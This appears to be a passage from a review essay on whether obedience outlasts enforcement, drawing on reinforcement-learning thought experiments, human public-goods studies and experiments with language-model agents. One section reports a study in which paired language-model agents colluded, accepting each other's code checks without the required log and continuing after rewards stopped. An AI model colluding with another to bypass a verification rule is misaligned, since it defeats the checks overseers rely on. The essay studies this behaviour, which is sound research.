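Based only on the agent's own conduct, the internal penalty for taking a fruit, minus that for leaving it, is 1.5(1 − 2y). This falls below the fruit's value of 1 once y passes one sixth, which takes 19 forced fruits at α₁ = 0.01. The test's 150 forced fruits would therefore erase the norm, and the agent would look as if it had only been slow to unlearn.

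The experimenter can detect this by fining the learner whenever it is forced to take the fruit. The equation has no term for fines, so y moves just as far as it would without them, whereas a cached value stays at about −1. If a trusted announcement then ends the fines, a planner whose norm has worn away will take the fruit, though the same announcement would not have led it to do so before the forced acts. The cached-value learner will still leave the fruit. However, forced acts may not change people's norms as chosen acts do, since somebody made to break a rule may not think any better of breaking it.

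Peers can weaken a norm even if the agent never takes a fruit. If all its peers take fruit and it doesn't, then, ignoring the authority, y settles at β₁/(α₁ + β₁). This exceeds one sixth when peers have more than a fifth of the influence of the agent's own conduct. A norm therefore need not last forever, but unlike a cached value, it does not change merely because the fines stop.

A cost that the agent learned from sanctions is a more difficult case. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, gave a simulated learner a second network that predicted a caregiver's rewards. The learner's total reward was

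U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Rₑ comes from the environment, Rₛ from the caregiver and Rᵢ from the second network. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. The learner kept up the behaviour after the caregiver left, while an ordinary learner soon lost it.

The caregiver in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's design gave rewards instead of fines, but the same design could produce an internal cost in the orchard. That cost would begin as a prediction of the warden's fines, and would last only if the second network stopped learning when the warden left, as it did in their design. If each unfined fruit moved a cost of 1.5 a tenth of the way towards 0, it would be below 1 after four fruits. An internal cost that keeps tracking the fines in this way is an expectation of punishment.

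### Agents that mix the four

Real agents may not fit a single row of the table. Westra and Andrews argue in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that the mechanisms behind norm-following differ between norms and between people. They cite the philosopher Daniel Kelly, who distinguishes internalizing a norm, which happens automatically and makes a person want to follow it, from avowing one, which a person does deliberately as a means of self-control. A person might avoid the orchard partly from conviction, partly from habit and partly from fear of the warden.

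A similar problem arises with deep networks, because their weights aren't divided into separate parts for costs, habits and beliefs. A policy-gradient agent may not store value estimates at all. The reward function is usually part of the training program, not the network, so the network may contain no internal cost. The tests can still show how the agent's behaviour depends on fines, experience and the rule, even if no part of the network corresponds to a row.

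When an agent has both an internalized norm and a lingering belief in the fines, one can hide a change in the other. Suppose a planner has an internal cost of 1.5 and also expects a fine of 2, so that taking a fruit worth 1 has a net value of −2.5. A trusted announcement that the fines have ended raises this to −0.5, but the agent still leaves the fruit. The experimenter can detect the change by varying the fruit's value. Before the announcement, the agent would take only a fruit worth more than 3.5, and afterwards one worth more than 1.5. The drop of 2 was due to the expected fine, and the remaining 1.5 is the internal cost.

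Testing how large a fruit must be before an agent will eat it works best with agents that can take its value into account beforehand. A cached-value learner would have to try each size of fruit, and those trials would change the estimate the experimenter wanted to measure.

### When the agent doubts the announcement

An agent that expects fines and doubts the announcement that they have ended will leave the fruit alone, and the experimenter may mistake its doubt for an internalized norm. The doubt can be reasonable, as it was for the planner that had just been fined.

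We can measure the belief separately by letting the agent bet on whether the next stranger who takes a fruit will pay a fine. An agent that expects fines should bet on one, so if it bets against a fine and still leaves the fruit, it has some other reason for its restraint. The insurer's promise also avoids the problem, because the agent doesn't have to believe that the fines have ended, though it does have to trust the insurer.

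Forcing the agent to take fruit doesn't require it to trust anyone's word, but a planning agent may suspect that the warden makes an exception for forced fruit. It would then learn nothing about the fruit it takes by choice. Extra exploration is slower, but its results are harder to dismiss because the agent picks the fruit itself and the warden has no reason to treat that fruit differently.

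## People after enforcement ends

Experiments with people usually begin with the announcement test, in which researchers tell participants that a fine no longer applies or move them to a new game that never had one. If people keep obeying, it is seldom because they mistakenly believe the fine still applies. But people, unlike the agent in the orchard, also respond to one another. They may keep following a rule because they expect others to follow it, because they have come to care more about others, or because they want to look good. Any of these could explain their obedience, as could habits or cached values.

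### Withdrawing a fine midway

Researchers often study cooperation with a *public-goods game*. In Mizuno and Shimizu's (2023) version, four people each received 20 points per round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each point returned only half a point to the person who gave it. The group earned most if everyone gave everything, but each member earned more by giving nothing.

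In some groups, anyone who gave fewer than 10 points was fined 12. After five rounds, the researchers announced that there would be no more fines, and the same groups played five more rounds. The average contribution was 14.1 points with the fine and 7.7 after it ended. In groups that never had a fine, the average fell from 8.5 to 5.7 over the same rounds.

In the first round after the announcement, the formerly fined groups gave about 10 points and the others about 7.6, and the margins of error did not overlap. The later difference, 7.7 against 5.7, was not statistically significant. Some cooperation therefore seems to have carried over briefly.

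Much of the drop came immediately, so people must have taken the announcement into account. A learner with only cached values would have kept giving until it found that giving less paid better. The design does not show why the rest of the cooperation took longer to fade. People may have repeated what they had done before, or they may have expected others to keep giving until the results showed otherwise.

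In *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) predicted that sanctions would leave people less cooperative than before. People who see others cooperate under sanctions may attribute that cooperation to the sanctions, and so trust the others less once the sanctions end. They ran one experiment in Hong Kong and another in the United States. In both, they fined low contributors in some groups and rewarded high contributors in others, then pooled the data from both kinds of group, so the results do not isolate the effect of punishment.

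The table gives the average share of their points, or of their working hours in the American experiment, that people contributed.

| Experiment | With sanctions | After sanctions ended | Never-sanctioned groups in the same later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (fines) | 71% | 38% | 29% |
| Hong Kong (fines or rewards) | 56% | 39% | 53% |
| United States (fines or rewards) | 60% | 31% | 30% |

Hong Kong was the only place where formerly sanctioned groups ended up cooperating less than groups that had never had sanctions. Even that result came from a statistical test that adjusted for first-stage contributions, which the sanctions had already affected. Mizuno and Shimizu copied the two-stage design because they expected to find the same harm, but they did not. In the American experiment, cooperation in the sanctioned groups fell from 45 per cent at the start to 31 per cent. It also fell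 in the groups without sanctions, from 49 to 30 per cent, so the sanctions may not have caused the decline.

The evidence that sanctions reduce trust is more consistent. In the American experiment, people who had played with sanctions rated their trust in the group at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for everyone else. Chen and colleagues report that Mulder and colleagues (2006) also found lower trust after a punishment ended, but no less cooperation than in groups that had never had one.

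Instead of sanctions, some of the American groups got an email from a fictional supervisor about the importance of group work. They contributed 63 per cent of their hours that week and 50 per cent the week after. This is promising, but there were only eight such groups, and the difference from the groups with no intervention was marginally significant. The comparison with sanctions is also uneven, because people could still remember the email after that week, whereas the researchers could cancel the fines.

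### Taking cooperation into another game

People who keep giving in the same game after a sanction ends may just be choosing from the same end of the scale as before. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms*, raise this problem about an experiment published by Falkinger and colleagues in 2000, in which the effect of a sanction lasted into the first few rounds after its removal and then faded. A better test is to change the game as well as remove the sanction.

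Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, did this with a first stage that made cooperation worthwhile without fines. Their 96 participants played a series of *prisoner's dilemmas*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one condition, both earned 4 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another with the same partner. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gained a player 1 point immediately, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, the player lost 3 points in each further round, and there were seven of these on average.

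In the other condition, defecting against a cooperator gained 2 points and there was only a 1/8 chance of another round, so the average loss in later rounds was at most about 0.4 points. As expected, people mostly cooperated in the first condition and mostly defected in the second.

Everyone then played several anonymous games once each. In the *dictator game*, a player divides a sum of money with somebody who has no say. People from the cooperative condition gave away 22.7 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for people from the other condition. In another game, players could repay a stranger who had trusted them with money. People from the cooperative condition returned 33.7 per cent, and the others returned 22.1 per cent.

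The effect came mainly from people who rely on quick judgement. The researchers measured this with three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. The first stage had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one problem wrong, but no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right.

The design rules out several explanations. Nobody could have feared a fine, and a partner in a one-off game cannot retaliate later. The researchers adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperative group did not enter the second stage richer. Expectations about the recipient's behaviour can't matter in the dictator game, because the recipient does nothing. People might still give more to recipients they think are generous, so the researchers repeated the test online with 237 people, using recipients who had not taken part in the first stage. The difference remained, at 27.4 per cent against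 16.5 per cent.

Either a rule of thumb or a changed preference could still explain the result. The word "habit" in the title has a looser meaning here, because neither this experiment nor the next one includes a devaluation test. The experiment also had no group that skipped the first stage, so the repeated games may have made one group more generous, the other less generous, or both.

Stagnaro and colleagues had 516 Americans play ten rounds of a public-goods game in groups of three. In most groups, a central authority inspected each contribution with a probability of 5 to 20 per cent and fined inspected players 1.5 points for every point they held back. People contributed about 83 per cent of their points in these groups and 46 per cent in groups without inspections. In a dictator game with strangers afterwards, people from the groups with fines gave 32.4 per cent and the others gave 25.3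 per cent.

The fines were too small to make full cooperation the most profitable choice. Holding back a point gained a player 0.5 or 0.6 points, while the average fine for it was at most 0.3 points (20 per cent of 1.5). People also contributed more from the first round, before they could have learned from being fined. They may have taken the inspections as a sign of what was expected of them, or as a reason to think others would contribute. Their later generosity could therefore come from ten rounds of cooperating with cooperative people, with punishment playing only an indirect part.

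Participants could also pay to reduce the earnings of a player who had taken money from someone else. Those who had played under a system of fines spent 28.4 per cent of their points on this and the others spent 25.6 per cent, but the difference was not significant. By contrast, Peysakhovich and Rand had found in a second experiment that people from the cooperative condition punished selfishness more. The researchers took this as a sign that people had acquired a norm that they would enforce as well as follow.

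The order of the games may explain the disagreement. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants decided how much to give just before they decided how much to punish. Stagnaro and colleagues varied the order, and the experience of fines increased later punishing only when the dictator game came first. They suggest that people who have just been selfish may avoid punishing selfishness because it would be hypocritical. If so, the first stage directly changed people's own behaviour but not what they would enforce. That change looks more like a rule of thumb about giving than a newly internalized norm.

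Order may matter for giving too. When the dictator game came first, people from the groups with fines gave 36.8 per cent and the others gave 25.2. When it came after the punishment game, they gave 28.1 and 25.5 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. The two orders did not differ significantly from each other, but a single task in between may be enough to weaken the effect.

### What people learn about one another

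Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) measured beliefs and preferences separately in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*. Groups of four played two public-goods games side by side for 20 rounds. In one condition, a player who gave less than the full 20 points in the first game lost all earnings from that game for the round. The second game had no such rule, but people in this condition still gave 3.4 points more in it than people in groups with no rule in either game. This increase was about 30 per cent of the rule's effect in the first game.

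The researchers then removed the rule and had people play one more round with the same group and another with strangers. They paid people for accurate guesses about what the others would give. They also asked each person how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. These answers can't depend on a guess about the others, because the question specifies the others' average contribution.

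People who had lived under the rule expected more from others and were also more willing to match what others gave, even when the others were strangers. Changed expectations therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the difference in what people actually gave to strangers was significant only for groups that had voted on the required level.

People had also answered the same questions before the 20 rounds. In the groups without a rule, contributions, expectations and willingness were all lower after the rounds than before, while in the groups with a rule they mostly stayed about the same. The rule seems to have preserved people's existing cooperation. If enforced giving had trained a strong habit, we would expect people to be more generous after the rounds than before.

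The effect on the unregulated game was not reliable either. In a follow-up, groups voted for either a full requirement or none. They chose the full requirement in 93 per cent of rounds, but contributions to the unregulated game rose by only 0.7 points, which was not significant.

In *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2018), people played prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. Before each pairing, a random draw decided whether defecting would bring a fine, and both players knew the result. Late in the session, people were about 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate if defecting had carried a fine in their previous pairing.

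Most of that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the previous partner's behaviour. A cooperative partner raised the chance of cooperating with the next person by about 13 points, while the previous fine added about 1 point, which was not significant. A habit of cooperating under fines should have carried over whatever the partner did. The researchers instead attribute the effect to people treating the next person better after being treated well. This is good evidence that a habit does not form within one pairing, but each pairing lasted only about four rounds, far less training than rats seem to need to form a habit.

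The fine had the opposite effect early in the session. *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2019), which analyses the same experiment, reports that people playing with a fine cooperated 54 per cent of the time if their previous pairing had had no fine, and 38 per cent if it had. This was because people were still finding out what the others were like, and fines made that harder.

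Suppose that half of all players always cooperate, and that the other half never cooperate without a fine but do so 80 per cent of the time with one. A partner who cooperates without a fine must be of the first kind. For a partner who cooperates under a fine, the probability of being of the first kind is only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56 per cent, barely above the original 50 per cent. Consistent with this, seeing a partner cooperate instead of defect in an earlier game raised later cooperation by 10 per cent if that game had no fines, but by only 5 per cent if it did.

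This explanation is close to the loss of trust that Chen and colleagues proposed, but it does not require anyone to become less willing to cooperate. People who have seen others obey only under threat have learned little about what others will do without the threat.

### Day care, police and parking

In the best-known case of a fine that backfired, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini introduced a small fine at day-care centres in Israel for parents who collected their children late. As Stagnaro and colleagues recount, the parents then came late more often, apparently because they began to see the fine as payment for the staff's time. When the researchers removed the fine, lateness stayed at the higher level for the remaining weeks of the study. Because the fine never suppressed lateness, the study provides no evidence of how long suppression lasts after a punishment ends.

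An internal penalty like the one in the orchard example could explain this. Suppose arriving late is worth 1 to a parent, but guilt about keeping the staff waiting subtracts 1.5. Arriving late is then worth -0.5, so the parent arrives on time. If a fine of 0.3 makes the wait feel like a paid service and removes the guilt, arriving late is worth 0.7. Removing the fine raises this to 1, so the parent has even less reason to be punctual unless the guilt returns.

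The study included centres without a fine for comparison, so a general rise in lateness is an unlikely cause. But this design does not show that a change in guilt was responsible. Parents may have concluded from the small fine that lateness was not serious, noticed that other parents were late too, or rearranged their afternoons and kept to the new routine.

Police crackdowns provide field evidence that obedience can outlast enforcement. Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 of them in *Police Crackdowns* (1990) and found that offending sometimes stayed lower for a while after the extra policing stopped. Police rarely announce the end of a crackdown, so potential offenders, like the agent in the orchard, may hold back because they still expect to be caught. Sherman proposed using this uncertainty by running short crackdowns that move from place to place. These cases don't show whether people kept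 obeying because of an outdated belief, a habit or a change of values.

Until 2002, diplomats in New York knew that their immunity protected them from parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that diplomats from less corrupt countries nevertheless had far fewer unpaid tickets. Fear of the city's fines cannot explain this difference. The diplomats may have brought a norm or a habit from home, but some may also have worried about what their own governments would think.

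### Aversion to acts that harm nobody

Fiery Cushman's theory suggests how punishment could leave a lasting moral aversion. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the same five. A planner that counted only deaths would treat the two choices alike. Cushman argues that pushing people has a low cached value because it has led to bad results in the past, such as crying victims and angry adults, while pulling a switch has no such history.

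If the aversion is to the act itself, people should feel it even when they know the act is harmless. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this in *Simulating Murder* (2012). They asked volunteers to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face, and told them that nobody would be hurt. These volunteers showed more constriction of the blood vessels, a sign of stress, than people who only watched such acts or who performed equally strenuous nonviolent ones. Those with stronger reactions were also less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma.

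The design makes it unlikely that the discomfort came from a belief that the act would do harm, distress at the sight of violence, or physical effort. It doesn't exclude embarrassment about pointing a gun at somebody who is watching, or a vivid thought of what a real gun would do. The volunteers carried out the acts, so the experiment measured discomfort, not restraint. It also didn't check whether the discomfort fades with repetition, as a cached value should.

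In *Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Explain Deontological Moral Judgments?* (2016), Alisabeth Ayars raised three objections to the theory. First, people learn to dislike many acts, such as touching a hot stove, without thinking them wrong, so a moral judgement must involve more than a low cached value. Second, there is little evidence for the theory's prediction that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgements. Third, people judge a deliberate push more harshly than an accidental one, and the theory needs extra assumptions to explain why intention matters.

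It is also unclear where the low value for shooting someone would come from, since few people have been punished for it. It might generalize from childhood punishments for hitting, or people might learn it by imagining the consequences, as a Dyna agent does. In the second case, the aversion would start as a prediction about harm and then persist without that prediction. But even if Cushman is right, the aversion need not be a habit in Miller and colleagues' sense, because most people have had no practice at deciding not to shoot someone.

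## Artificial agents after the sanctions stop

Researchers can erase an artificial agent's memory or run the same agent twice from the same moment, which they can't do with a person. This should make it easier to find out why obedience outlasts enforcement. But in many experiments on sanctions, the artificial agents punish one another, so punishing is a second learned behaviour that can persist or fade.

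### When the visitors are also the wardens

Suppose ten agents visit the orchard once a day, and each takes a fruit by chance on one visit in 40. An agent that can learn from what happens to others sees a fruit taken about every four days, but takes one itself only about every 40 days. A group can therefore discover that enforcement has ended much sooner than a lone agent can. But if every agent always obeys, none of them ever sees a violation go unpunished.

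Now suppose there is no warden. One other visitor, chosen at random, sees each taking and can impose the fine, and the orchard's owner pays that visitor 1 for doing so. Imposing a fine takes effort worth 0.2, so the cached value of fining is 0.8. When the owner stops paying, the reward for imposing a fine falls to −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a visitor gives up fining after imposing 16 fines without payment. This takes about 640 days, because each visitor catches somebody only about once every 40 days.

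Throughout that time, anyone who takes a fruit is still fined. The visitors can begin to learn that fruit is free only after the fines stop, and this takes them about 280 more days. Their obedience outlasts the owner's payments by about 920 days, although none of them holds a norm. If they obeyed perfectly, the fining and the obedience would both last forever, because nobody would ever impose a fine and learn that it no longer earned a payment.

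### A taboo on harmless berries

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained groups of agents that had to learn both to obey and to punish. The agents collected berries worth 4 points each in a simulated grid world. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard for the agent to connect the poison with its effect.

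In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that then hit it with a "punishing beam" gained 15 points while the offender lost 35. An agent that hit an innocent one lost 20 points, and its victim lost 35. Other groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, which the researchers call a silly rule.

Successful punishments became more common as the agents got better at punishing, then declined along with violations. So the agents had to learn to punish before they could learn to obey. In the groups with the silly rule, violations eventually fell faster and to a lower level, perhaps because the extra violations gave the agents more practice. These groups also earned more in the middle of training, but not at the end.

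Some groups with only the useful rule later relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but none of the groups with the silly rule did. The researchers leave the cause open and note that such relapses are common in deep reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that the agents had too few offenders left to practise punishing the right ones.

The game rewarded agents for punishing throughout, so its results don't show what happens when enforcement ends. Groups without any taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, so if the sanctions ended and the avoidance faded, the agents would probably go back to poisoning themselves. If they also went back to eating the harmless berry, they would earn 4 points each time. Both berries had brought the same punishment, so an agent that knew only about the punishment could not tell which berry was still worth avoiding.

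### An agent with a motive to punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, went a step further by letting the group's rules emerge from its own sanctions. Each agent had a classifier, a network that it trained on every sanction in the group to predict which behaviour the others would disapprove of. The agent also received an extra reward:

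- +α if it punished behaviour that its classifier expected the group to disapprove of
- −β if it punished any other behaviour
- 0 if it did not punish

In one game, the agents could replant berries in three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Groups with the classifier settled on a single colour more often and earned more. But some groups enforced blue, which no agent preferred.

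The extra reward depends only on how the agent punishes others. Breaking the rule carries no internal penalty, so under the definition of an internalized norm used for the orchard, these agents comply with the rule without internalizing it. If the researchers disabled the punishing beam, obedience would depend on estimates learned while it worked and could fade, but the motive to punish would remain in the reward function. One of the experiments on spillovers found roughly the opposite pattern in people, who gave up selfishness more readily than they punished it.

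Vinitsky and colleagues also faced the problem of perfect obedience. Once a behaviour disappears, the classifier gets no new examples of the group punishing it, and may forget that it is punished as training continues on other examples. They therefore froze the classifier after the first 50 million steps. When they let it keep learning in a second game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell.

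They suggest that the classifier may have forgotten how to classify the suppressed behaviour, which could then return. They couldn't establish this, and they also suggest that agents that had begun to cooperate may still have received stray punishment, from which the classifiers learned to predict disapproval of cooperation. Freezing the classifiers solves either problem, but it would leave the agents enforcing an old rule if the group changed its mind.

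### Learning a rule from other people's obedience

A group can pass on a rule without sanctions. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, mention a model by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan in which agents use Bayesian reasoning to infer norms from a list of candidates. In the orchard, a newcomer that reasons this way could learn the rule just by watching.

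Suppose the newcomer thinks a rule against taking fruit is as likely as not. It assumes that visitors would take fruit on half of their visits without a rule and on 2.5 per cent with one. Each time it sees a visitor leave the fruit, it multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.975/0.5, or 1.95. After ten such visits, the odds are about 800 to 1. The newcomer would reach the same odds if the fines had ended years ago and the older visitors held back only because of uncorrected estimates, since their behaviour would look the same. The newcomer's own obedience then becomes evidence for the next arrival.

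None of these three designs switches sanctions off after training. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off in their own simulation, but its agents followed fixed formulas instead of learning from the results of their actions. Ten agents harvested a shared resource and could punish any that took more than an agreed amount. When the researchers disabled punishment at step 15, cooperation collapsed.

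Those agents changed mainly by copying others. When agent i met agent k, it adopted k's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ(Pₖ − Pᵢ)))

where P is each agent's recent payoff and δ sets how strongly payoffs matter. Small random changes kept new strategies coming. Once overharvesting went unpunished it paid better, so it spread to agents that had never tried it. That makes the collapse good evidence about imitation, but it tells us little about a learner that has to try the forbidden act itself.

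### Three places where a language model can keep a rule

Agents built on language models usually don't learn by updating a value after each act. Their behaviour depends on three things, which change in different ways.

| Where the rule is | What can change it | What happens in a fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts | further training | the rule is still there |
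| The record of past events in the model's input | new events, or deleting old ones | the rule is gone unless somebody copies the record |
| Current instructions | editing the instructions | the rule applies if the instructions still contain it |

Suppose developers use fines to train a language model to leave forbidden fruit alone, then freeze its weights. Even if the model then took the fruit a thousand times without a fine, its weights would stay the same. Any unlearning would have to come from the record of the conversation, which the model receives as input. As unfined fruit accumulated in that record, the model might well become bolder. In a new conversation, without the record, it would hold back again, much as a rat's fear returns in the room where the rat learned it.

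A rule kept only in the record disappears when somebody deletes the text, however firmly the agent seems to hold it. Wiping the record can therefore test whether the rule is kept there.

### A practice that outlived its reward

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran such a test on a practice that agents had learned from reward rather than punishment. Two copies of a language model each checked a piece of computer code and then judged the other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after seeing the complete log of how it was done. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but messages could hold only 200, so the agents could obey the rule only by rejecting everything.

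But the reward encouraged agents to accept work, because most of it was sound and each correct judgement earned both agents 10 points. After a few episodes, many pairs began to accept each other's work based on a short summary. Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents do this in the same episode.

Once a pair of agents had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule.

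| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
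| Never rewarded | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward stopped without notice, the agents only stopped seeing reward reports, so they may have acted as if rewards were still being counted. That explanation is unlikely, because two of the three models hardly changed when they were told that "from this episode on, rewards are no longer paid". The third, GPT-6-Luna, colluded less, but in only 8 of its 15 histories, which could be chance. Deleting the instruction to maximize reward made no further difference to that model.

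This persistence is easier than the orchard agent's, which gives up a reward of 1 each time it leaves the fruit after the fines have stopped. After the reward stopped in Cahyono's game, accepting and rejecting both earned nothing, so the agents gave up no reward by carrying on. They were still breaking a rule, though, and the notice reminded them that it had not changed.

The notice also worked much better in a small pilot where GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code. Five pairs colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after a silent stop, but in only 1 of 25 after being told of the stop. The same model can therefore pass or fail the announcement test depending on the task.

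### Why the penalty did so little

The unexplained penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted work without the full log, but a correct acceptance still earned 10. If nine pieces of work in ten were sound, accepting would be worth an average of 9 points without the penalty and 9 − 10 = −1 with it, while rejecting would be worth 1 in either case. On these figures, the penalty made accepting worse than rejecting by only 2 points, and the agents had just four episodes to learn this.

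The models also had to work out why their reward was lower. When the message named the violation, they no longer had to do this, and GPT-6-Luna colluded less in all 15 histories. The other two models mostly kept colluding, so even a clear explanation of the penalty was not enough to stop them, at least over four episodes.

### Repetition or a remembered lesson

A language model tends to continue the pattern in its input, so the agents might have kept accepting just because the record was full of acceptances. Cahyono tested this with an *inertia control*. It used histories cut off before the first collusion, when the record was mostly rejections, and then changed the rule so that a summary was enough. Agents that only repeated themselves would have kept rejecting, but 88 of the agents' first 90 verdicts were acceptances.

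This rules out blind repetition, but the comparison is imperfect. The early rejections followed an instruction that the control then changed, whereas the later acceptances went against an instruction that stayed in place when the reward stopped. The control therefore shows that new instructions can override a history of obedience, but a history of acceptances may still influence behaviour on its own. The control is also weakest for DeepSeek, whose histories contained only about two rejections before the cut.

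A second pilot gives better evidence about what the record contributed. Cahyono stopped the reward for five GPT-6-Luna pairs without telling them, and varied how far back they could remember. Pairs with their full history colluded in 72 per cent of the next ten episodes. Pairs that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 24 per cent of the first five and in none of the next five, when they could no longer remember any rewarded episodes. Pairs that remembered only the last two episodes stopped colluding at once.

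A value-free habit would have grown stronger with each repetition, rewarded or not. Here, the unrewarded repetitions were not enough to sustain the practice without the memory of the rewarded ones, so the practice looks more like the result of a lesson, stored as text, about what had been rewarded.

What the agents learned could be stored in several parts of the record at once. Deleting their past messages to each other ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45 per cent in Gemini and left it at 100 per cent in DeepSeek. DeepSeek's reasons for its earlier verdicts, or its private notes, were apparently enough to sustain the collusion. Deleting only part of the record is therefore a poor test of whether collusion depends on it.

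To test suppression in the same way, a researcher would fill agents' records with fines for a forbidden act, stop the fines, and compare agents that were told of the change, agents that were not told, and agents whose records were wiped. Cahyono's results make it plausible that restraint would outlast the fines too. But the agents in that experiment kept doing something that had worked, while a restrained agent would have to keep passing up something it could now have without being fined.

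### Cooperation among new strangers

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, asked whether language-model agents keep cooperating when they move to a new group, as people sometimes do. Ten agents played ten rounds of a public-goods game in which each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to its giver. Some groups included one or two programmed players that always contributed everything. Contributions fell over time in groups without programmed players, held steady in groups with one and rose in groups with two.

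The agents then played a single round with "9 new strangers". Those from the cooperative groups did not give significantly more than the others. Giving depended more on the model than on its earlier experience. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave generously, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. The exception was that GPT-4.1 gave more after playing with two generous players in a game where everyone could see individual contributions.

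Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had not internalized a norm of cooperation, but their test could hardly have shown otherwise. The agents' weights were frozen, and before the last round the researchers deleted everything except a summary of each agent's beliefs. Anything the agents had learned could survive only in that summary. People who move to a new game keep their memories, so a fairer comparison would have kept each agent's full record and changed only its partners.

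The cooperation also came from good examples rather than sanctions, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would carry over a rule that others had enforced against them.

### When instructions outweigh experience

Sanctions can fail even while they are in force. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, placed ten agents, all running the same Grok model, in a simulated town where they could punch, threaten, steal and burn down buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction.

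In the third of the four studies, one agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But Anchor's written profile contained the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation, and in its reasoning Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict. Crimes also raised an agent's influence, which set its pay. Anchor was following its instructions, so this is weak evidence that language models in general ignore punishment.

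The other nine agents behaved differently. In the previous study, they committed 39 crimes over five runs without enforcement, 18 when witnesses had to prove a crime, and 9 when a signed record could prove it. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the runs varied widely. If the decline is real, the agents may have responded more to their instructions than to experience, because the prompt told them how reliably crimes would be proven. In the third study, the nine agents received only three sanctions in total.

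Agents in the town also kept trying to enforce the rules after enforcement had stopped working. In the fourth study, the agents belonged to three organizations, and in some runs the one that judged complaints cheated to protect its own members. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. Victims in the other two organizations still filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, as the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. The researchers had expected them to give up.

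The agents may have kept reporting crimes out of habit, but their instructions also still said that "a reported crime is proven from the record", and they may have been acting on that sentence despite two days of failed complaints. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to remove the sentence and see whether the agents kept reporting.

Gupta and colleagues saw something similar with language-model agents that began with a one-sentence norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". When fish were plentiful, groups of smaller models with such norms sometimes caught so little that agents starved. The researchers think the agents stuck to their initial norm because they revised it only through what they read and could not copy a better strategy directly.

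### Punishment that brings no obedience

An experimenter has to check that punishment produced obedience before asking whether the obedience outlasts it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play a public-goods game with and without a punishment stage, in which they could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. In people, the option to punish raises last-round contributions by about 12 of 20 tokens. In six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of small models, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

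One reason may be that some models punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more were also punished more, so giving less would have been a sensible response. That can't be the whole explanation, because the size with the largest fall showed no such pattern. Calling the punishment a "fee" or "deduction" had no consistent effect, so the wording was not responsible. Teo's program counted any answer it could not read as no punishment, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

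Other models cooperate well while rarely punishing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents chose each round between a group that could reward and punish its members and one that could not. Llama-3.3-70B chose the first group more than 99 per cent of the time and contributed 18.7 of 20 tokens, about as much as people in a similar experiment. But it used about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards, while people punished more often than they rewarded.

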